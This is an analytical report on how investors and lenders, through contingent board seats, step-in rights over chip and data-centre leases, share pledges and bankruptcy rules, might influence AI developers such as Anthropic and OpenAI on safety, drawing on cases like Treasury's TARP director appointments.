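The missed-dividend trigger would not be much use to an investor worried about AI safety. It takes a year and a half to take effect, and a developer can release several models in that time. Preferred shares in start-ups also often carry no fixed dividend, so there may be no payment to miss. The extra board seats, separate vote and automatic end are still useful, because an investor could attach them to a different event.

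During the financial crisis, the US Treasury invested in banks on a large scale, on terms that let it appoint directors after missed payments. In October 2008 it began buying preferred shares, and in some cases debt, under the Capital Purchase Program. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of the preferred shares paid cumulative dividends of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. When a bank had missed five quarterly payments, Treasury could ask to send an observer to board meetings. After six, it could appoint up to two directors. The bank paid them, and they were supposed to act in the interest of the bank and all its shareholders.

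Banks could refuse an observer from the Treasury, but not the directors it appointed. Banking Exchange counted 48 banks that accepted an observer and 12 that refused. American Banker's *Treasury Punishes Two Banks for Late Dividend Payments* describes the first appointments of directors, two at First Banks in Missouri and one at Royal Bancshares in Pennsylvania. First Banks owed more than $32 million in unpaid dividends and interest on a $295 million investment.

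### How banks responded to the threat

Mücke and colleagues used the program to test whether managers would try to keep an investor's directors off the board. Of the 572 banks they followed from May 2009 to October 2019, 195 missed at least one payment. If managers didn't mind Treasury's directors, a sixth missed payment should have been no more unusual than a fifth.

Economists counted how often a bank ended a quarter with a given number of missed payments. They found 3.4% fewer cases of five missed payments than of four, but 24% fewer cases of six than of five. They also measured how each bank's total changed over the following quarter. The total rose by one if the bank missed its next payment, stayed the same if it paid on time, and fell if it caught up on old payments.

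| Payments already missed | Average change in the next quarter |
|---|---|
| One, two or three | +0.77 to +0.80 |
| Four | +0.64 |
| Five | +0.42 |
| Six | +0.77 |

Banks close to a sixth missed payment, which would give Treasury the right to board seats, therefore paid much more often than banks further away. No other restriction in the program began at the sixth missed payment, so the board seats are the likely reason. A bank with cumulative shares could end Treasury's right by paying what it owed, yet the last row shows that banks returned to roughly their earlier behavior after the sixth missed payment. For an investor, the seats were more effective at deterring that missed payment than at getting banks to catch up afterward.

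In 2013 Treasury announced that it had abandoned its policy of appointing directors. According to Pezone's (2023) summary of the study, banks that had missed fewer than six payments then let their capital ratios fall. These ratios measure a bank's cushion against losses. The banks seem to have kept a larger cushion partly so that they could keep paying Treasury, and to have stopped once Treasury no longer threatened to appoint directors.

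Treasury appointed directors at only 16 of the 162 banks that became eligible for them. It had to hire search firms and vet candidates, and it concentrated on larger banks. Most appointees were bankers with more than 20 years in the industry, according to Banking Exchange. An investor in an AI developer would face similar costs, and might struggle to find people who understood both the technology and the work of a board.

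After the directors arrived, the 16 banks became more profitable, had a smaller share of bad loans, manipulated their reported earnings less and paid their chief executives less, compared with similar banks in the program. But Treasury chose where to appoint directors, and it may have chosen banks that were about to improve or that had more room to do so. The two groups had followed similar trends before the appointments, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. The sample of 16 banks is also small. A 2021 draft of *The Carrot and the Stick* stated that the appointments "led to" better performance, but the published version (2024) states only that they "were associated with" it.

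Citigroup brought in new independent directors in 2009 as part of a deal with Treasury, and in October 2012 its board forced out its chief executive, Vikram Pandit. The number of banks eligible for a Treasury director because they had missed six dividends then began to fall, and more of these banks bought back Treasury's shares. An approaching rise in the dividend rate from 5% to 9% also gave them a reason to leave the program, but other banks in the program faced the same rise and did not speed up their exits. This evidence comes from a single event, however, and Citigroup's new directors had not been appointed under the six-dividend rule.

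The study is good evidence that executives will go to some trouble to keep an investor from appointing directors. How they do this depends on what triggers the investor's right to a seat. A bank could stay below six missed payments only by paying, and Treasury knew whether the money had arrived. If the trigger were a number of reported safety incidents, a developer could avoid it either by having fewer incidents or by reporting fewer.

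### Board control in venture capital contracts

Venture capital investors usually want a board seat from the beginning. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe a seat as one of the main ways in which these investors limit the risk of buying shares in a start-up. A seat lets them influence the hiring and firing of executives, the budget and any sale of the company. A struggling start-up may have to sell new shares at a lower price than before, and the new investors may demand a new board as a condition of investing. They can gain control this way without any earlier contract clause, because the company needs their money.

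Kaplan and Strömberg's *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) remains the standard study of what venture capital contracts contain. They examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies, the same investments that Hart used as evidence for his theory. Investors held a majority of board seats in about a quarter of the financings, and founders did in roughly one in seven. In the rest, neither side had a majority, so outside directors, often chosen jointly, could settle disagreements.

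The contracts treated board control, shareholder voting control and claims on the cash separately, so a founder could lose one and keep the others. If the company did badly, the investors tended to take full control. As it improved, the founders kept or regained more power. If it did very well, the investors kept their share of the profits but gave up most of their special rights, usually because their preferred shares converted into common shares when the company went public.

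These results fit the theory that control should move to investors in bad times. But they come from the contracts themselves, so they show which rights investors had, not how often they used them. The deals also date from the 1980s and 1990s, and few of those founders could have negotiated as Anthropic's did. If a company does well enough to go public, its investors may lose their contingent rights in the conversion, at about the time its models reach the most people, unless they negotiate for those rights to survive.

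### What one or two directors can do

The two new directors on Fernhill's board of nine can change the result of a vote only if the other seven are split four to three. Suppose four of the seven favor releasing a model that has failed a safety test. If both new directors side with the other three, the board votes five to four against release. If all seven favor release, it goes ahead, though the new directors can object and ask for their objections to be recorded in the minutes.

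A charter can change this arithmetic, because section 141(d) allows some directors to have more votes than others. If each of the two newcomers had four votes, they could outvote the other directors eight to seven and would control the board. Founders would strongly resist that. A charter could instead give the newcomers extra votes only on whether to release a model that had failed a stated test.

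Much of a board's detailed work happens in committees, which can exercise most of its powers. The full board normally decides who sits on them, so an unfriendly majority could keep the investor's directors off any committee that reviews AI safety. Fan and Nguyen propose a law that would require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. An investor negotiating a contingent seat could ask for a guaranteed place on such a committee, which might be worth more to it than a second seat on the full board.

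Information may be the most valuable thing a single director gains. Under Delaware law, a director may examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Those records would include safety test results, incident reports and warnings from staff. A shareholder's right to inspect records is much narrower, and a lender generally sees only what its contract entitles it to see. Executives also have to answer a director's questions knowing that the director can check the answers.

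Even a board majority can have limited power. Fan and Nguyen recount how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Within days, almost all of the company's roughly 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors were pressing for his return. He was back in less than a week, with a largely new board. Two directors just installed by an investor would depend even more on the cooperation of staff who could easily find work elsewhere.

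### Whom the appointee serves

An investor's appointee owes the same duties as every other director, and those duties can conflict with the investor's interests. *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation* (2013) concerned the $60 million sale of a software company by a board that included several appointees of its venture investors. Preferred shareholders received about $52 million and managers about $8 million. Common shareholders got nothing, and one of them sued. The Court of Chancery held that the directors should have considered the common shareholders' interests and criticized them for not doing so. They escaped liability only because they proved that the common shares had been worthless before the sale.

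An appointee to an AI developer's board therefore could not vote to delay a model just because the investor wanted to protect its money. The appointee would need a reason connected to the company's interests. Such a reason would often exist, because a serious accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. At a public benefit corporation, the likely harm to other people could also be a reason.

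A director who learns of a danger and ignores it risks liability. After a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the company's directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board that never asked about dangerous models could face the same argument. Such claims are hard to prove because the plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not merely that they made a poor decision.

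### Confidential information and competing companies

The investor will want to know what its director has learned, but a director generally has to keep board information confidential. In *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024), a director of the gene-sequencing company Illumina who worked for the investor Carl Icahn gave Icahn's funds privileged board documents. The Court of Chancery did not let the funds use the documents in a lawsuit against other directors because, although the funds had nominated him, they had no contractual right to appoint a director and too few votes to elect one on their own.

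An investor with a contingent seat would be in a stronger position because it would have a right to choose the director. The company could still require a confidentiality agreement, or withhold legal advice about a dispute with that investor. Once a developer's shares trade on an exchange, insider-trading law might also require an investor that learned of an undisclosed safety failure from its director to stop trading the shares until the news was public. Some funds would prefer to stay off the board and remain free to sell.

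Antitrust law restricts who can take the seat. Section 8 of the Clayton Act prohibits one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small competing sales. US enforcement agencies also apply it when one firm places different people on the boards of two competitors. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, resigned from Apple's board in 2009 while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating links between the two companies.

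Antitrust limits on board ties between competitors are a serious obstacle in AI, where some of the largest investors compete with the developers they fund. A Google executive could hardly sit on Anthropic's board while Google sells Gemini models. Google could nominate an independent expert instead, but antitrust agencies might still object if that person took instructions from Google. A venture fund with a partner on one developer's board would have the same problem placing a partner on another's. Investors who expect this can agree in advance on a list of independent candidates, which would also save time when the trigger occurs.

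### Loans that fall due when the board changes

Lenders have also used the reverse arrangement, a clause called a proxy put, which lets them demand repayment if most of the board no longer consists of "continuing directors". These are usually the directors in office when the company borrowed the money and any successors they approved. Lenders say they need to know who will run the borrower. The clause also helps the existing directors, who can warn shareholders that voting them out will leave the company with a very large bill.

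The drug company Amylin had $575 million of convertible notes with such a clause when two investors nominated rival candidates for its board in 2009. In *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals*, the Court of Chancery held that the existing directors could approve the rivals for the purposes of the clause while still campaigning against them, if they believed in good faith that electing the rivals would not seriously harm the company or its shareholders. The court also warned that a clause might be unenforceable if it did more to discourage shareholders from voting freely.

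Four years later, an investor tried to replace the board of SandRidge Energy. The directors told shareholders that this could force the company to buy back $4.3 billion of debt at 101% of its face value. They could have removed that risk by approving the rival candidates, but they refused. The debt was trading above the buyback price, so its holders had little reason to sell it back. In *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy* (2013), the court held that directors could withhold approval only if the rivals posed a specific and substantial risk to the company or its creditors, for example because they lacked integrity or planned to loot the company. The court barred the board from campaigning against the rivals until the board had approved them.

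Some lenders responded with a stricter version, the dead hand proxy put, under which the existing directors could not approve anyone first nominated in a contested election. Healthways, a health services company, had one in a loan from SunTrust Bank. In *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. Ballantine* (2014), the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims that Healthways' directors had breached their duties by agreeing to it and that SunTrust had helped them do so. The parties later settled. After that, lenders that asked for such a clause had to consider that shareholders might sue them too.

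The courts objected to these clauses because they attached a financial cost to shareholders' votes. A board seat that investors gain only after a default raises less concern, since it gives one group of investors a vote and leaves the other seats unchanged. But a lender to an AI developer might also want repayment if the directors most concerned with safety left, such as those appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the clause named particular directors, or let the existing board decide who could replace them, it would face the same objections. A safer option for the lender would be a promise that the company would always have a working safety committee with access to test results, whoever the shareholders chose to sit on it.

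## Step-in rights over data centres, chips and pledged shares

Some lenders negotiate a step-in right, which lets them take over a defaulting party's place in a contract or project, temporarily or permanently. AI developers rent much of their computing power from companies that borrowed to buy the chips. A right to take over one of those leases could therefore affect a developer faster than a new director on its board.

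### How lenders take over a project

Step-in rights are most developed in project finance, where a company created for one project borrows most of the cost and repays it from the project's income. A government might promise such a company monthly payments for 25 years to build and maintain a hospital. If the company does poor work and the government ends the contract, the lenders are left with a claim on a company that has no income. So before lending, they ask the government to sign a direct agreement, which gives them a chance to rescue the project before the government ends the company's contract.

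The British Treasury's guide to public-private partnerships, *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012), sets out the usual step-in procedure. The government must notify the lenders and wait before it ends the contract. The lenders can appoint a representative who takes on the company's rights and duties alongside it. Later they can withdraw, or transfer the contract to a new company that has the money and skills to perform it. Periods vary between projects, but lenders commonly get two to four months to decide whether to step in, and can then stay for a year or more.

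A data centre could have the same arrangement. Suppose a special-purpose vehicle borrows $2 billion to build one and rents it to Fernhill for ten years. Fernhill signs a direct agreement with the vehicle's lenders that gives them 90 days' notice and a year of step-in.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Repeated power failures give Fernhill the right to end the lease, and it notifies the lenders |
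| Days 1 to 90 | Fernhill may not leave while the lenders repair the fault or decide whether to step in |
| Day 90 | The lenders appoint an operator to run the building |
| The following year | Fernhill pays rent as before, and the operator must provide reliable power |
| End of that year | The lenders return the building to the vehicle or transfer it to a new owner |

The lenders have taken the place of Fernhill's landlord, and they have no more say over Fernhill than the landlord had. To put pressure on Fernhill, a financier would need the right to take over the tenant's side of the lease.

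Lenders also usually take a pledge of the shares in the special-purpose vehicle. If the vehicle defaults, they can sell the whole company to a new owner with its building and contracts still in place, which is often simpler than moving each contract separately.

Lenders may choose not to use these rights, because whoever steps in takes on costs and liabilities. When the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, it left two British hospitals unfinished. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that private investors and lenders had found no affordable way to complete them, and the government took over the work. A direct agreement is often most useful to lenders for the notice it gives them and the time to negotiate.

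### Anthropic's chip leases

Anthropic's two large chip financings also use special-purpose vehicles, but the main right to take over a lease belongs to a supplier. The Business Times reports that the June 2026 deal is called Big Sky. The chips are mostly tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google developed for AI and Broadcom helps design.

| Role | Big Sky, June 2026 | October 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
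| Owner of the chips | AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle | A new special-purpose vehicle |
| Tenant | Anthropic, for five years | Two Anthropic subsidiaries, for five years, with a guarantee from the parent |
| Senior debt, repaid first | $30 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Junior debt, repaid afterward | $4.5 billion | Roughly $18 billion |
| Broadcom's maximum exposure | $29 billion | About $43 billion |

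Most details of Big Sky come from *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development. Funds managed by Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive, so that they don't lend much before the equipment that secures the debt is in place.

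Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged the senior debt in the October deal. Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of the junior debt at a yield above 10%, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026).

If the customer in the June deal defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, according to its quarterly report (Broadcom, 2026). Either would reduce what Broadcom owes under its guarantee. If it took over the lease, it would pay the rent and could use the chips or find another tenant for them. The report refers only to "a customer", but Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, matched the description to Anthropic using other filings and announcements.

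Suppose Anthropic defaulted on Big Sky with all $34.5 billion of the debt outstanding. If the racks sold for $20 billion, the senior lenders would get all of it, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed. The junior lenders would get nothing from the sale. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the sale would repay the senior lenders in full and leave $2 billion for the junior lenders. Partly because of this difference in risk, junior lenders charge 8.5%, while senior lenders charge 5.75% on most of their money.

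In the October deal, Broadcom promised to cover any gap between the sale price and 72.5% of the rent still owed. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion. Broadcom loses a dollar for every dollar the sale price falls below $29 billion, so it has good reason to take over the lease if it knows a customer who would pay more than a buyer at a forced sale. Observer notes that Broadcom can also sell the racks back to their original seller at a fixed price under certain conditions.

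Nobody knows what used AI chips would sell for in a large default. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, argues that lenders underestimate the chance of finding a second user. He points to Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026 but had its aircraft taken over by new operators. But many airlines can fly the same aircraft, while TPUs have fewer potential users. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies are set up to use them, according to UA.News.

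### What a default on the leases would cost

Anthropic could face much larger payment demands under its leases than under its bank credit line, which it has apparently hardly used. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that certain "payment or performance defaults" could make a substantial portion of its lease obligations due immediately. The same defaults could limit its use of the convertible notes it planned to pay some of the rent with.

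The prospectus puts total rent on the Broadcom-related leases at about $161.2 billion before interest, nearly a fifth of Anthropic's total commitments. If half of that fell due at once, Anthropic would owe $80.6 billion. Its cash reserves might cover that, but it would then have far less to spend on everything else. A lessor with a valid right to accelerate the rent could therefore negotiate large concessions.

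A performance default is usually a breach of a promise other than the promise to pay. In an equipment lease, the lessee typically promises to insure and maintain the equipment and to use it lawfully. An AI accident would not normally breach those promises unless it also involved unlawful use of the equipment or damaged it. A lessor that wanted a right triggered by safety failures would have to add it to the lease.

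Broadcom may have more reason to do so than the senior lenders, whom it protects from much of the loss. Its maximum exposures on the two deals total $72 billion, more than the $66.7 billion of debt Broadcom owed in May, although they may not peak at the same time. Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would rise if it supported several such deals in a short period. Blackstone's funds also have a strong motive, since they hold junior debt without Broadcom's guarantee. But junior lenders usually have to wait while senior lenders decide how to enforce.

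Broadcom profits from selling more chips, which could make it reluctant to enforce a safety clause that slowed Anthropic down. Anthropic disclosed that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create potential conflicts of interest.

A clause in one of these leases could spread to others. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe Big Sky as the first transaction on a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028, with OpenAI among the intended customers. Lawyers on later deals will probably start from the first deal's documents. A safety clause would be easier to add while those documents are still new, but Anthropic would have to agree to it.

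### Google's guarantees of data-centre rent

Anthropic rents space for the chips at five data centres from Fluidstack, a cloud computing company, which rents the sites from the project companies that own them. Those project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion. Google supports Fluidstack's rent at all five sites, but only once a site is operating and Fluidstack's lease there has begun, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*. Until then, lenders depend on the sites' developers to finish the buildings.

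The terms differ between sites. At Lake Mariner, near Buffalo, New York, Google can pay rent that Fluidstack has missed and take over its lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt, according to Epoch AI. This is close to a traditional step-in right, since Google can cure the default or replace the defaulting tenant. The project's debt still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because Google's support has limits and construction could run late.

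Google would take Fluidstack's place, not Anthropic's. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack might be unable to pay its own rent, and Google could end up controlling the building that houses Anthropic's chips. Fluidstack could also fail even if Anthropic paid on time. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, so it would have a reason to keep Claude running, but it also sells the competing Gemini models. In property finance, tenants often protect themselves with a non-disturbance agreement, a promise that they can stay if someone else takes over the building. Anthropic would need a similar promise from Google.

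### CoreWeave's control over cash

CoreWeave rents AI chips to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a review of the company's filed agreements, explains that its lenders rely on security over particular customer contracts. One loan advances 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another. Press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI.

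Several of these loans contain a cash trap. Suppose a customer pays $100 million a month and the loan payments take $70 million. Normally the remaining $30 million goes to CoreWeave's parent company. If a material breach of the customer contract creates a right to end it, the $30 million stays in the deal. In CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, the parent's bankruptcy has the same effect. This gives the lenders better protection without requiring them to run a data centre. CoreWeave has not disclosed that any cash trap has taken effect, and says it is complying with its covenants.

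The lenders have a claim on OpenAI's payments for computing power, but no control over how OpenAI uses that power. They also want the payments to continue. Under one loan, changing a customer contract in a way that cuts its value by 3% or more triggers a clause on repayment. If OpenAI decided to train models more slowly for safety reasons and asked to rent fewer chips, CoreWeave would have a financial reason to refuse. However, OpenAI can end an order and recover unused prepayments if events outside CoreWeave's control delay the service for 30 days.

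### SpaceX's chips and the limits lenders sought

SpaceX's financing program, Project Saturn, also relies on a lease. A special-purpose company that Atlas SP manages, with backing from Apollo, buys Nvidia chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years, according to Asianet Newsable. In November 2026 Apollo and Goldman Sachs put the financing at about $44 billion. Moody's rated the program's main bonds one notch above SpaceX's own debt.

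SpaceX leases chips from an Apollo-managed company, and the lease it has filed shows what such lenders can demand. Each quarter SpaceX pays one-twentieth of the financed cost plus a fixed return, reportedly even if the equipment fails. On $1 billion of chips, that is $50 million a quarter before the return. A developer with such a lease could switch off a dangerous model, but it would still owe the rent, so a long pause would save it little money.

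The *Financial Times* reported in November that lenders had tried to stop SpaceX from launching the pledged chips into space. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wants to build data centres in orbit, and the lenders feared they could not recover and sell chips in space after a default. *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon’s Genius Idea* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an earlier proposal that would have let lenders legally challenge a launch. SpaceX told the lenders it planned to use the chips on Earth, according to UA.News' *SpaceX creditors sought to ban launching pledged chips into space*. It is unclear whether the final agreement includes the restriction.

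The episode shows that lenders will ask a powerful AI company to limit its operations when those operations threaten their collateral. An unsafe model usually wouldn't threaten the collateral, because chips that have run a model capable of cyberattacks are worth as much to the next user as any others. A lender would have more reason to worry if a safety failure could lead a government to shut down the data centre, or drive away so many customers that the developer couldn't pay the rent.

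The rights in these financings differ considerably:

| Financing | Known right | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chip leases | Broadcom may take over the lease or have the racks sold | Replacing the tenant |
| Lake Mariner | Google may pay missed rent, take over the lease or pay to end it | Curing the default or replacing Fluidstack |
| CoreWeave's loans | Lenders may keep surplus cash in the deal after certain breaches | Control over money |
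| SpaceX's filed chip lease | SpaceX must pay even if the equipment fails | Protection of rent |

### SoftBank's OpenAI shares

A lender can also gain a claim on an AI developer's shares by lending to one of its shareholders. The Japanese investment group SoftBank sought a $10 billion margin loan, which would be secured by its shares in OpenAI. In May 2026 it cut the target to as little as $6 billion because some lenders doubted that they could value shares in a private company. The loan would run for two years, with an option for a third, according to The Decoder's *SoftBank reportedly slashes OpenAI-backed loan from $10 billion to $6 billion*. By July SoftBank was seeking $10 billion again and offering a corporate guarantee, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026). The guarantee would let lenders pursue SoftBank itself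 if the shares didn't cover the debt.

In a typical share pledge, the borrower keeps the shares, the votes and any dividends until an event of default. The lender can then sell the shares and, if the contract allows, vote them until the sale. Private companies often restrict who can buy their shares, so a lender might need OpenAI's cooperation to sell. Even with the votes, the lender would not control OpenAI, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's board.

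Margin loans usually have a further trigger, a fall in the value of the pledged shares, which a safety failure could set off even if the contract doesn't mention safety. Suppose SoftBank borrowed $10 billion against OpenAI shares worth $25 billion and promised that the loan would never exceed half their value. If a serious accident at OpenAI cut the value of the shares below $20 billion, SoftBank would have to repay part of the loan or pledge more assets. If it did neither, the lenders could take the shares.

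This trigger works best for listed shares, whose price changes every day. OpenAI's value becomes clear mainly when it raises money, which could be months after an accident. A guarantee from SoftBank also gives lenders less reason to watch OpenAI closely, since they would worry mostly about whether SoftBank could pay.

### What bankruptcy would stop

When a company files for bankruptcy, the automatic stay keeps most creditors from seizing its assets or ending its leases without the court's permission. If Anthropic filed, the owners of its chips could not simply collect them. Anthropic could decide which leases to keep, but if it was still deciding 60 days into the case, it would generally have to start paying equipment rent again. To keep a lease, it would have to make up missed payments and show that it could meet future ones. The stay would not normally protect Broadcom, so lenders could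 still call on its guarantee.

Gray's comparison with aircraft is weaker here. Under section 1110 of the US Bankruptcy Code, lenders and lessors can take back an airline's aircraft after 60 days unless the airline keeps up its payments and fixes its defaults. AI chips have no such exception. A court could also decide that a chip lease was really a loan, for example if the lessee could keep the chips at the end for a token price. The lessor would then have a secured claim on the chips instead of a right to get them back.

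Bankruptcy law generally voids a clause that ends a lease if the tenant becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy. That rule would probably not void a clause triggered by a safety failure. But a lessor that had not ended the lease before the bankruptcy filing would still need the court's permission to end it.

A default caused by a past accident could also be impossible to cure, because the company can't undo the accident. In *In re Claremont Acquisition Corp.* (1997), a federal appeals court did not let a bankrupt car dealer transfer its franchise to a buyer. The dealer had stopped operating for longer than its franchise agreement allowed, and it could not cure a closure that had already happened. Congress later amended the law, and other courts have disagreed about such defaults. An AI developer could argue that it had fixed the cause of an accident, but it would have much less to argue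 about if the contract stated what counts as a cure.

### Control of computers without control of the model

If Broadcom took over Anthropic's chip leases after a safety failure, it would control a great deal of computing power but not Claude's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which Anthropic could copy to other computers. Anthropic's researchers would still work for Anthropic, and its managers would still decide which models to release. Anthropic also relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit, so Claude could probably keep running on other machines, with less capacity.

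Losing the leases could slow the training of new models, but it could also leave less computing power for safety research and misuse monitoring. The next tenant might be a less careful developer, since Broadcom or a lender would have a financial reason to choose whoever paid the most. For the leases to serve safety, the contract would have to limit who could rent the chips next.

A lender that wanted control over the model could ask for its weights as collateral. It might get them without asking, because security over all of a company's assets can include trade secrets and software unless the agreement excludes them. It therefore matters whether the security that Anthropic's banks took covers Claude's weights.

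Model weights are poor collateral in some respects. They lose value quickly as newer models appear, and their value could collapse if someone leaked a copy. A buyer would also need staff and software to run them well. Selling them is dangerous because a buyer with enough computers can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove safeguards. Each transfer is also another opportunity for theft, and nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy.

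American law requires a lender that seizes collateral to sell it in a commercially reasonable way. If the lender rejected the highest bidder on safety grounds, the borrower or other creditors might sue. In bankruptcy, a court would have to approve the sale, but the pressure to accept the highest offer would be similar. The Bankruptcy Code provides for an ombudsman to examine the privacy effects of selling certain personal data, but not for an expert on dangerous AI models. The court appointed a privacy ombudsman when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025.

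Lenders and developers can avoid much of this by excluding model weights from the collateral. If a lender insists on including them, the agreement could require a secure custodian to hold them and limit any sale to buyers that both sides had approved before the default. Limiting the buyers would lower the price the lender could expect, so the lender would probably lend less against the weights.

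## The rights investors hold at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

Taking over Anthropic's chips would not remove its managers. Only the board can do that, and outside investors have little say over who sits on the board at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX. Trustees and founders choose Anthropic's directors, a nonprofit chooses OpenAI's, and Elon Musk controls the vote at SpaceX. Investors have influenced OpenAI's structure more by attaching conditions to their funding than by voting.

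### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic closed its Series C round in 2023, it created a class of shares for a new trust, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The shares carry no claim on profits, but they let the trust's five trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

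*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a five-member board on which the trust would choose one director at first, then two and eventually three. The increases depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising certain amounts of money.

Unlike the seats that preferred shareholders gain after missed dividends, the trust's board seats came with the company's success and went to people with no money invested in it. This design makes sense because each funding round brings in more investors who want a return, and the trust gained power as that pressure grew. The triggers were also easy to verify because they depended on dates and the amount the company had raised.

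By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), lists who filled them. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left its appointees with three of six votes. The chief executive normally breaks ties, so for about five months Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote, even though the trust had the right to appoint a majority.

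NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. They also receive advance notice of some major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to persuade their directors to object, or to replace those directors.

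A trust that elects most of a board is unusual but has precedents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic with The New York Times Company, where a family trust holds most of a class of shares that elects about 70% of the directors. That family has its own money in the newspaper. Anthropic's trustees have less to lose personally than the family does if they slow their company down, but also less reason to watch it closely.

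It is unclear whether Anthropic's trustees would use their power for safety. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the newest trustee, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the arrangement under increasing pressure.

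### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before its shares began trading. The amendment describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A and Class N shares give holders a financial stake in the company.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share |
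| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders belong to | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

The Class F share's voting weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues more stock, so new investors can't dilute it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that a majority of the founders usually decides how to cast the share's votes. If they can't agree, the votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Any four of the seven founders can therefore outvote all the other shareholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes.

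The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. That is more than the 1.127 billion shares Anthropic (2026) reported in the completed public offering.

Venture investors appear to have lost a board seat in the listing. If Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected, did not approve certain new issues of stock, terms that protected existing investors from dilution took effect. According to loops, an earlier charter also required either the preferred shareholders' director or 61% of the board to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. If Anthropic's preferred shares converted into common shares at the listing, as is usual, the founders now control the election for that seat too.

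Anthropic's suppliers have even less voting power. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners bought about $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026). This brought the total raised to $119.5 billion, including the additional Class A shares the banks bought under their option. Class N shares carry no vote, but they generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

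Broadcom's new shares give it no say over directors, but its right to take over chip leases after a default could seriously disrupt Anthropic. Google had accepted similar limits earlier. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google's stake in Anthropic came with no votes, board seat or board observer.

### How the trust can lose its majority

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) counts four of Anthropic's seven directors as the trust's choice. But Mowshowitz warns that one of those seats is "trickier" because the trust needs a board committee's consent to fill it. Without that seat, the trust would choose three of the seven directors.

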